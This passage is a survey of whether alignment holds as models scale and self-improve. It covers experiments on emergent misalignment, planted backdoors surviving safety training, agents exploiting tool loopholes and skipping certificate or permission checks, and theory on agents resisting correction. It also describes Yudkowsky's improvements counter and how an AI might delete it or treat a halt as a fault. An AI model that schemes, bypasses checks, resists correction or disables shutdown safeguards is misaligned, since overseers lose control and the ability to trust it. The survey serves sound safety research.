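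Christiano thought that Yudkowsky often confused two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepted only the first. He expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at this gradually. Developers would keep training it as it improved, so they would not have to make a safeguard carry over from a very weak system to a very strong one in a single step. An AI that held back its abilities would also do badly in training that rewards impressive work, so people would see AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI could build molecular nanotechnology. They could also study early examples of AI that behaves well only for show.

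He was less hopeful about institutions. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it in time.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, argued that AI progress would be gradual in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and in the discussion below it. He wrote that there would be many AI systems, each with more ability and real responsibility than the last. A disaster would come as a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thought it much more likely that failures would be visible and would grow, so people would have had "many shots and missed them all" if things still ended badly.

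Commenters on Barak's post disagreed about what those shots could teach. One wrote that gradual progress does not close the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Another answered that the two situations might still be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

A further comment described a case in which early failures would help little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scheming AIs can hide reliably once their ability reaches 50 and can take over at 80. Researchers can then study schemers only below 50, but their methods have to work all the way to 80. The schemers they catch may also be unlike the ones they miss. Barak replied to this kind of worry that a weak model is unlikely to care only about taking over and to wait for a later model to do it. If he is right, gradual progress gives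 people many useful warnings, but it gives them far fewer if models do cooperate across generations.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised the book for making a case that evidence cannot test. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. But when Barak asked what evidence from current models would change his critics' expectations, one commenter wanted to see failure rates near zero on safety tasks already within the models' abilities, such as never lying in their written reasoning and never deleting a whole codebase. Continued failure on these tasks would make it hard to argue that the methods will work on stronger systems, though success would not prove that they will.

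### How alignment has changed with size

Experiments on models of different sizes can test part of this dispute, but the results are mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 13 models after training them on code with security holes, which can also make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. Larger models tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and damage. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion weights, deteriorated most. The smallest, with 4 and 8 billion, hardly changed, so tests on small models alone would have made the training look nearly harmless. One model with 20 billion weights improved. The correlation depends on the models above 200 billion weights, and an earlier study that stopped at 32 billion had found no significant trend.

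In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models to imitate their own answers to harmful requests when the prompt included a cue such as the word "Excellent". Misalignment rose more with each increase in model size, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The smaller models had complied more readily to begin with, so they had less room to get worse.

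Canale's own measurements are more encouraging. Canale measured how much computing power it takes to bring models of different sizes up to the same standard on a given problem, and assumes that this amount is proportional to N^α, where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the computing power needed grows more slowly than the model, so alignment takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with model size.

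| Problem | α | Effort for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

The classifiers had up to 2.6 billion weights, and the other models had between 0.5 and 72 billion. For sycophancy, the data were too uncertain to show whether α is below 1. For false answers and risky dispositions, α rose towards 1 among the larger models.

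Canale also proved that a trend fitted to small models can underestimate the total effort when several problems contribute to it and grow at different rates. Suppose that, for a model of size N, one problem takes N^0.5 units of effort and another takes 0.01 × N^1.2. At sizes 1 and 10 the second problem adds little, and a curve through those two points predicts a total of about 118 units at size 10,000. The true total is about 731, most of it from the second problem.

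Canale ran an experiment that comes closer to the treacherous turn, planting a backdoor in models of five sizes so that a hidden trigger would make them misbehave. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but it survived safety training at four of the five sizes when the trainer did not know the trigger. These models had no plan to deceive anyone, but as in a treacherous turn, the trainer had to correct behaviour that stayed hidden.

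Whether a larger model is safer can also depend on the model family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules under pressure to meet performance targets. In 12.5 per cent of cases, the larger of two gpt-oss models was unsafe where the smaller had been safe. The larger model's extra ability helped it find loopholes in its tools' source code, which it exploited, while the smaller one ran the tools with their default settings. With two Qwen3.6 models, extra ability helped the larger one recognise ethical limits. It was safe where the smaller was not in 16.2 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.2 per cent.

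Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models fail consistently or at random. They usually had a model answer each question at least 30 times, then divided its error into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. An AI that steadily pursued a wrong goal would show mostly bias, but errors became more random the longer models reasoned. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

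Such an erratic AI would also struggle to keep up a deception through hundreds of tests. But random error can become a larger share of the total because consistent error has shrunk. If a small model has 30 units of consistent error and 10 of random error, and a large model has 10 of each, the random share rises from a quarter to half while the amount of random error stays the same. Many of the questions also tested knowledge, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with power.

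Anthropic's more capable recent models are not consistently better aligned. Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. But Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than the older Mythos Preview, and its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in an Opus model. These models differ in training as well as in size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

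A better-aligned model can also be more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but also as more capable of working around restrictions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's view that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's comparison with a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. If a model misbehaves half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

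### Bacteria and psychology

In September 2026, Amodei argued that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so studying their alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

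The experiments with insecure code support Amodei, since small models showed almost no sign of a problem that was severe in large ones. But biologists did learn from bacteria how genes work, and much of that is true of people too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also began on models much weaker than those of 2023 and is still in use. Amodei has an interest in the comparison as well, because it helps to justify his company's decision to keep building. And Yudkowsky and Soares could use the same comparison to argue that Claude may be as poor a guide to superintelligence as the models of 2023 were to Claude.

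How early useful safety work can start depends on what might stop its results from applying to stronger systems. Researchers can study weak supervision at almost any stage by having a small model supervise a larger one. They can practise looking for hidden flaws by planting some. To study behaviour that no model can yet produce, they have to wait until mild forms of it appear. Ord's point that distant problems are hard to see clearly applies most to this kind of behaviour.

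The most informative model for that last kind of work is the strongest one that still cannot do serious harm. Researchers have until its successor is built to study it. If AI has cut that time from a year to a month, they have only a month, unless the developers choose to wait.

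## Do goals and safeguards survive repeated self-modification?

Developers who give one model good goals still know little about whether its successors will keep them. The goals have to be passed on to each new model, and losses too small to notice in one generation may add up to a serious one after a hundred. Early theorists looked for a guarantee that a program could change itself any number of times without harm, as long as it made only changes it could prove were good.

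### Changes that come with a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a program on paper. A Gödel machine starts with a problem-solving program, which may be quite poor, and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, a formula that scores how well the machine is doing.

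The machine searches for possible rewrites of its code and attempts proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now will bring higher expected utility than keeping its current code. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the machine cannot prove that it should accept a mediocre rewrite if that would rule out a much better one it was about to find. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite would be the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

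Schmidhuber's machine must prove that a change to itself is an improvement under its present utility function, so it would not swap its goal for an easier one. But it protects the goal as written in the formula, which may not be what its designers meant. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11. If a machine with that axiom could prove that tampering with its sensors would produce more 11s, it would count the tampering as an improvement.

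Requiring proof also rules out some useful rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some rewrites that would help, even with unlimited computing power, and a real one would also have to ignore any rewrite whose proof takes too long to find. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who thought that people could not do much about such cases either. But people routinely adopt improvements without proof. Nobody can prove that a newly trained neural network will be better than the old one, so developers train it and test it, and a developer who waited for proofs would soon fall behind.

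Proof is more practical for narrow guarantees. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and in language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each change. Such a proof could establish that a rewrite leaves a safeguard's code unchanged, which would have helped Lenat when one of Eurisko's heuristics was inflating its own score. But nobody knows how to state honesty as a property of a network's weights, so a proof could not establish that new weights leave the model honest.

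### Trusting a smarter successor

A system that builds a smarter successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this the Vingean principle, a name Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave it in 2013, after Vernor Vinge. The parent system therefore has to trust its successor on more general grounds. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning.

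A parent's simplest general argument for trusting its successor is that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons in the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent relying on formal proof cannot in general argue like this, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement P and any proof system T that can handle arithmetic, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself. A proof system of this kind can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement.

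Suppose that a parent uses T, and builds a successor only if it can prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor also uses T, and takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

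The parent can establish step 1 by examining the successor's code. But it needs step 2 for every action the successor might consider, because it cannot foresee which ones the successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 only for actions it can already prove safe, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. If T proved step 2 for all actions, it would also prove that all actions are safe, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

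One way around this problem is to give the parent a stronger proof system. Let T1 be T with an added axiom that T's proofs are sound. A parent that uses T1 can trust a successor that uses T. Repeating this up to T100 allows a line of 100 successors, but each has to use a weaker system than its parent, and the last, which uses T, cannot approve a successor that also uses T. Soares and Fallenstein pointed to partial solutions in toy models. They also noted that many of the difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics, so replacing certainty with high confidence does not automatically remove them.

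It is unclear how much this matters in practice. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on the subject by Fallenstein and Soares, conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defended formal proof as the best model then available of how a system might reason about a successor it could not simulate. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, thought the obstacle important for self-improvement that continues to superintelligence. For more limited aims, the commenter preferred to assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, which might make good behaviour easier to prove. That assumption fails once AI redesigns the learning algorithm too.

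The Löbian obstacle prevents a parent AI from having one very desirable kind of guarantee about its successor, but the successor could still be trustworthy. An AI could build a successor without that guarantee, as human developers do now. It might also become able to build a stronger successor before it can judge whether to trust one.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Omohundro argued informally that agents protect their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. In their example, designers build an AI to win at chess through a text interface. The AI discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that returns the maximum score of 1 whatever happens on the board.

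In the model, an agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so a steady score of s is worth s/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects to average 0.6 if it keeps its goal. If it changes the goal, it will stop trying to win and will average only 0.1 by the old standard. Everitt and colleagues distinguished three types of agent, which would value the two choices as follows.

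| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that a change will not affect its later moves | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how a change will affect its later moves | 6 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent makes the change, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its goal or damage itself by accident. A realistic agent refuses, and Everitt and colleagues proved that if it always chooses perfectly, every modification it makes is harmless by the standard of its original goal, however many opportunities it has to modify itself.

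This result offers limited comfort because the original goal may be wrong, and a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to keep learning what people value, it may prefer to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so it does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

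The proof assumes a perfect decision-maker, which no real system is. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption and considered agents that choose perfectly given a slightly wrong goal, picture of the world or discount factor γ. The possible loss for such an agent does not grow with time, because it never makes a change that looks worse to it. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, it can lose no more than about 0.2 of a possible total of 10.

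An agent that chooses imperfectly can do much worse. Suppose that it may accept any action whose value, by its own reckoning, is within ε of the best. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most it can lose is

min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 1.7 at step 50 and the whole 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a loss of 1.7 at step 50 counts as only 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that leads to it. With γ at 0.99, the agent gives the future more weight, and it could lose everything only after more than 900 steps.

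These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues did not expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. Each step is also a single decision by one agent, and such decisions may be far more frequent than new generations of AI. The result probably depends most on the assumption that nobody can correct the agent along the way. Tětek and colleagues see it as a further argument for research on corrigibility.

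*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* gives a milder answer in a related piece of theory, extending a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about when an agent has no reason to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its future choices will be best. If that knowledge is off by up to ε, a self-modification can look better than it should by no more than about ε. The agent would stop wanting such changes altogether only if the error shrank towards zero as the agent learned.

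### Do errors build up or die out?

Whether goals survive many generations depends on how often they are lost and whether they can be recovered. Suppose that each generation keeps some property, such as honesty towards its developers, with probability 0.99, and that a lost property never returns. The property then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10 generations, but only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 (0.99 to the power 100). To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations, it would need a probability of about 0.999 of surviving each one.

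Repair can keep a property from being permanently lost. If each generation that has the property has a 0.01 probability of failing to pass it on, and each generation that lacks it has an even chance of being followed by one in which it is restored, the property is present about 98 per cent of the time in the long run. The chance of repair depends on the property. If a model has become worse at refusing dangerous requests, developers can notice and retrain it. If it has become less honest with its developers or less willing to accept correction, it may hide the change, and the chance of repair could be close to zero.

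Many flaws are matters of degree, and a slightly different calculation suits them better. Let e(t) be the amount of error in generation t, and suppose that

e(t + 1) = a·e(t) + b.

Here b is the new error that each generation introduces, and a is the factor by which any correction or amplification multiplies the old error. If a is below 1, the error approaches b/(1 − a), which is 5 when b is 1 and a is 0.8. With b still at 1, an error that starts from zero reaches 100 after 100 generations if a is 1, and about 138,000 if a is 1.1. The worst case for Tětek's imperfect agents follows the same equation until the loss reaches its ceiling, with b at 0 and a at 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9.

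Christiano argued in 2017 that a sufficiently corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible over time. It would help its developers find its flaws, including any in its corrigibility. When working on a successor, it would point out faults in the training data that could reproduce its own mistakes. He described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls towards the bottom from wherever it starts. In terms of the equation, corrigibility would keep a below 1.

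Suppose each generation's error is a times the previous generation's error, plus b. A basin has edges, so a should depend on how large the error already is. For example, b could be 1, and a could be 0.8 for errors below 10 and 1.2 for errors above that. A line of models that starts with an error of 8 then improves to 7.4 in the next generation and ends up near 5, while a line that starts at 12 goes to 15.4 and keeps getting worse. If Christiano is right, the first self-improving system can be imperfect, but developers need to get it inside the basin before they give up control of it. They would also need a way to tell where the edge is, which nobody has.

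Soares and Fallenstein argued that correction may not fix every flaw. An AI that is unsure about human values can reduce its errors about them by learning from people. But it would still have an incentive to resist changes to its learning rule, so any error in that rule would persist. Penalising manipulation and deception does not solve the problem either, since the AI could resist correction in ways that fall just outside the definitions of those words.

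Correction also depends on someone noticing the error. If visible flaws shrank by half in each generation while hidden ones passed on in full, the total would appear to improve with each generation until the hidden flaws dominated. The new error added per generation, b, may also grow. If each generation departs further from its parent than the last one did, it may introduce more new error, and the level towards which the total settles would keep rising.

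Short experiments cannot easily show whether *a* is below or above 1. If *b* is 1 and the initial error is zero, the error after 5 generations is about 4.5 when *a* is 0.95 and about 5.5 when *a* is 1.05. After 20 generations the errors are 13 and 33, and after 100 they are 20 and 2,610. A study of five cycles would need very precise measurements to distinguish a line of models whose error will level off from one whose error will keep growing.

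### Experiments on repeated self-improvement

Most systems tested so far are far from the agents described in theory. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) classifies them partly by what remains after each round. A system that revises an answer but keeps no trace of the revision shows "local improvement". One that stores a lesson, a tool or new weights for later use shows "persistent adaptation". The survey reserves "recursive development" for systems that change how they generate, judge or accept later changes.

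In one illustration of why persistence matters, two coding agents both find a way around a permission check. The first keeps nothing from the episode, so it can't pass the trick on. The second saves the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again. A model trained on the second agent's work may pick up the same shortcut.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured drift over up to 20 cycles. It tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 63 programming problems, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions that invite false answers. Its drift index combined changes in the output's meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution, and the paper set 0.44 as the critical level.

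| Task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

On average, the index rose at first and levelled off within about five cycles, as the error in the equation does when a is below 1. Results varied by task: drift trended upwards on 68 of the 189 tasks and was flat or falling on the other 121.

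This is weak evidence that the model's goals were stable. The index tracks text, and a model can reword an answer completely without changing its goals, or become less honest while its style stays the same. A flat index may mean only that the answers had stopped changing. The procedure also halted a run when the index passed the critical level, so an average below that level partly reflects that rule. The paper also reports the share of tasks that converged inconsistently, as both 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent, and only the higher figure matches its count of 173 tasks.

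The model kept to all the rules for code and mathematics, which were exact and easy to check. The rules on truthfulness were harder to enforce. More than half of the violations of these rules were fabrications, and another 28 per cent were cases of overconfidence. The model also gained less quality for each unit of drift after the first two or three cycles. Sahoo and colleagues suggested that users of such loops might stop after five to seven cycles, when they would have most of the benefit.

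*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that retain changes as they work, whether by updating the model, storing memories, making tools or revising their workflow. It found that each kind of change could lead to harm, even in agents built on the best language models. In some agents, safety training lost part of its effect. Some created insecure tools and then reused them, and others learned to exploit the rewards they received during use. For example, a customer-service agent that remembers which replies earned high ratings might learn to grant refunds it should refuse. Adding instructions to the prompt helped but fell far short of solving the problem.

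The best evidence of a flaw passing down a line of successors comes from a deliberate attack. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task-solving agent and its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno tampered with the benchmark that guided the process so that some tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The rewriting agent then added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check.

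Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks that had not been in the benchmark. The flaw survived even when the system kept evolving with a clean benchmark. A likely reason is that code without the check still works, so a benchmark that rewards only working code doesn't favor versions that restore the check. For this kind of flaw, *a* is close to 1.

Other studies suggest how *a* could rise above 1. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores a system used to accept its own changes rose while its answers became less correct by an outside measure. Gong and colleagues point out that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator has already approved, each round may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots. Traits can also pass from one model to another through generated data that shows no visible sign of them, so developers cannot rely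 on reading the data to stop a flaw from spreading. But Gong and colleagues caution that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the failures may have another common cause, such as a shared training method.

Of these systems, only Hyperagents clearly changes its own method of improvement, and it rewrites the agent built around a language model rather than the model itself. In none of the experiments does a model design and train a more capable successor that then does the same. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that existing self-improvement loops are too rigid for that, because they generalise poorly across kinds of task and scale poorly as the agent becomes more capable. Low drift in a fixed loop is therefore only weak evidence about a system that redesigns the loop. The models in these experiments also had no known motive to hide a flaw,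 whereas a capable successor with bad goals might have one.

Testing each version before it builds the next may not be enough to keep later versions safe. Some coding agents edit their own code, producing a branching family of versions, and researchers usually use benchmark scores to choose which branch to extend. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score doesn't always match its potential for further self-improvement, so the highest-scoring agent may not have the best descendants. They studied ability rather than safety, but a version that passes every safety test could likewise have less safe descendants than one that fails a few.

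Pu and colleagues propose a better experiment, which they call paired continuations. Researchers would copy a system when it revises its improvement procedure, then run one copy with the old procedure and the other with the new one, on equal budgets. Comparing the two lines of successors would show how the revision affected their abilities and safeguards. Existing studies of revised procedures have looked mainly at ability. Pu and colleagues also cite another survey that found little evidence on whether a system stays repaired once it resumes changing itself. Christiano's argument depends on repairs that last.

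## How far ahead should each safeguard be built in?

If repairs to a self-improving system may not last, its developers have good reason to build in safeguards before the system needs them. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) still has the most detailed schedule for this. It ties each safeguard to an ability rather than a date, so an AI should already have the safeguard against a mistake by the time it is clever or powerful enough to make that mistake.

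### Goals that the AI could be wrong about

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist any change to them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as a best guess about something outside itself that its programmers know more about than it does, so that it would treat their corrections as useful information.

In his example, the AI gives an action a 90 per cent chance of being good. Out of 100,000 such actions, 90,000 are good. The programmer approves 72,000 of these, wrongly condemns 9 and says nothing about the rest. Of the 10,000 bad actions, the programmer condemns 9,000, wrongly approves 100 and says nothing about 900. If the programmer approves an action, the chance that it is good rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If the programmer condemns it, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, despite the AI's high starting estimate. Silence raises the chance slightly,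 from 90 to about 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions.

Attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. An AI might aim to satisfy whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's word for benefiting people and not harming them. It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to satisfy. If it aims to satisfy its present description of Friendliness, it will resist both tampering and its programmers' improvements. To reject the tampering and accept the improvements, it has to aim at what the description approximates. Yudkowsky warned that a badly built system might have only adjustable strengths for its goals, and that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one". Such an AI would probably pursue whatever events raise those strengths.

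The AI also needs some understanding of why its programmers hold the goals they do. Yudkowsky called the principles behind people's goals "shapers", such as the belief that everyone's interests count equally. An AI that knows these principles can recognise when a programmer has made a mistake. It might first learn that people do not always type what they mean, when a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it. Later lessons would cover factual mistakes and eventually mistakes in moral reasoning. Programmers could also tell the AI that something seems wrong to them for reasons they cannot fully explain, and it would look for those reasons.

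The most ambitious feature was the ability to question the goal system itself, which Yudkowsky called causal validity semantics. The AI would regard its design as the product of human intentions that might have been carried out incorrectly, as when someone typing "friendly" adds a stray "q". If the programmers decided that their method of representing goals was a mistake, the AI would help them replace it. An AI without this feature could accept a new goal but not understand that its method of representing goals was flawed.

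### The schedule

| Safeguard | When the AI needs it |
|---|---|
| A counter that halts self-improvement | As soon as it can improve itself recursively, however primitive it is |
| Uncertain goals, with programmers' statements as evidence | When it can resist changes to its goals, or work out that it should protect them |
| A basic grasp of the principles behind its programmers' goals | When its decisions start to depend on why their statements count as evidence |
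| The ability to question its goal system | When it can suspect that its programmers are fundamentally wrong about its purpose, and the suspicion could do harm |
| A full understanding of those principles, and tested skill at questioning its goal system | When it has any real general intelligence |
| Enough knowledge to seek guidance and wait for it | When a hard takeoff is even remotely possible |
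| The ability to keep improving its own goals and goal system | Before anyone can expect a hard takeoff to go well |

Some of these safeguards also have an earliest possible date. An AI cannot question its goal system until it knows that it has source code and where the code came from. Moral philosophy is harder still, and Yudkowsky expected a young AI's conclusions about it to be useless, or right only by coincidence. Programmers could start teaching it early so that the AI learned from being wrong, but would have trouble testing whether the teaching had worked.

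He conceded that the AI's grasp of moral principles might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible, since the timing of that point depends on computing power and programming skill. Starting earlier would not help, because the AI would not yet be intelligent enough to learn what it needed. The only option left is to hold back the AI's self-improvement until the safeguards are ready.

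### One step ahead, or as far as possible

Yudkowsky gave companies and research projects different advice. A company that seriously expected its AI to eventually surpass people should work "one step in advance", finishing each structural feature one stage before further growth required it. It should also supply the 10 per cent of the moral content that would have 90 per cent of the effect. He accepted that companies have limited time for safety, and that their customers may not want a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive about layoffs. The main aim was to make later safeguards easy to add. A program whose goals all derive from one explicit goal system is much easier to rework than one whose drives are scattered through its code.

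Yudkowsky argued that a project that set out to build a seed AI, as his own Singularity Institute did, should give the AI all the safeguards and moral content that a mind of its intelligence could usefully represent, two or more steps before they became unavoidable. He called this supersaturation. At its limit, the programmers could do nothing more to significantly improve the odds, and they would not expect any feasible test to reveal a catastrophic error.

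A company that works one step ahead has only one stage to discover that a safeguard does not work, and the stages get shorter as AI speeds up research. If one training run produces two stages' worth of new abilities, the company may have no margin. Supersaturation leaves a longer margin, but more of the work goes untested because the AI cannot yet do the things the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

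The division between companies and research projects also no longer works well, because the organisations now closest to self-improving AI sell products. They would be held to the lighter standard, even though the heavier one matters most for them. Yudkowsky did say that a company's safeguards should grow with its AI's intelligence, computing power and ability to improve itself. He also warned that a company caught in a hard takeoff with only the lighter safeguards would have a lot of work to do and might not be able to do it fast enough.

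No one had to follow the schedule. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable" and hoped instead to send an adviser to other AI projects. He wanted any project in a hard takeoff to call this adviser, who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the neglect of politics a fundamental error.

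### Controlled ascent

A controlled ascent is a temporary halt in self-improvement. If an AI becomes capable of a hard takeoff before its safeguards are ready, the programmers ask it to wait while they finish them. Yudkowsky thought that no sensible goal system could justify a permanent delay, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a temporary one.

The simplest version is an "improvements counter", which needs no advance in AI research. He recommended it for every recursively self-improving program, even one as primitive as Eurisko, which Lenat had run with no safeguard against a takeoff except that one was impossible. It works as follows:

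1. The program adds one to the counter whenever it creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. On a normal day it makes about 1,000 such improvements.
2. Programmers who have watched the system and seen nothing wrong press a button to approve its improvements up to, say, half an hour ago. The counter then covers only the unchecked ones.
3. At 10,000 unchecked improvements, the program sends the programmers an early alert.
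4. At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers, but keeps running.
5. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. It might get this far because some of its learning is automatic and continues during the halt.
6. At 51,050, separate emergency code shuts it down if it has not already done so.

The program checks the total after every improvement. An hourly check would be too infrequent, because a fast machine might improve a great deal in an hour.

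Yudkowsky first described a limit on the number of improvements in 24 hours, then the more general limit on unchecked improvements. The difference matters when growth is gradual. Suppose a system makes 1,000 improvements on the first day and the daily number grows by 20 per cent each day while nobody checks them. After n days the total is 5,000 × (1.2^n − 1), which is about 48,500 after 13 days and passes 50,000 during day 14. The early alert goes out on day 7. A limit of 50,000 in one day does not take effect until day 23, when the system has made almost 300,000 improvements.

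But if the programmers approve everything at the end of each day, the unchecked total starts again from near zero, and both limits take effect on day 23. The counter therefore works only if the programmers really check the changes. A programmer who presses the button out of habit disables the alarm just as the system is speeding up. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a system makes 10,000 improvements an hour while the programmers watch and keep approving them. That is almost three a second, so their approval can mean only that the system still looks normal from the outside.

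The counter also doesn't measure how much each improvement matters. If each of 50,000 improvements makes the system 0.001 per cent more capable, the total gain is about 65 per cent. If each makes it 0.01 per cent more capable, the system ends up about 148 times as capable, but the counter shows the same number. Yudkowsky acknowledged this weakness and noted that an AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought the counter provided 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. False alarms would be useful too, since a system left running overnight shouldn't change so much that its programmers can't recognise it in the morning.

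### When the system has to agree

A counter in ordinary code works only on an AI that does not understand its own code. A more mature system might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. It might also notice that it had been off for eight hours and could no longer improve itself, and treat this as a fault to fix. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that an AI of intermediate ability should have the limits at 50,000 and 51,000 as part of its own goals, with separate code enforcing only the limit at 51,050. The programmers could keep that code secret if the AI, on finding it later, would agree that it had once been fallible enough to need it.

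The AI values self-improvement only because a more able AI should serve people better, so it has a reason to stop when further change without outside guidance may make it serve them worse. On Yudkowsky's illustrative scale, the value of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 once the AI passes 50,000 unchecked improvements, and to −10,000 after 51,000. Improvements it has already made keep their value, so it has no reason to undo them. An AI that understood the purpose of the limit might report changes that the counter had missed. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with uncertain goals and a belief in its own fallibility could accept this reasoning, even if it could not have thought of it unaided.

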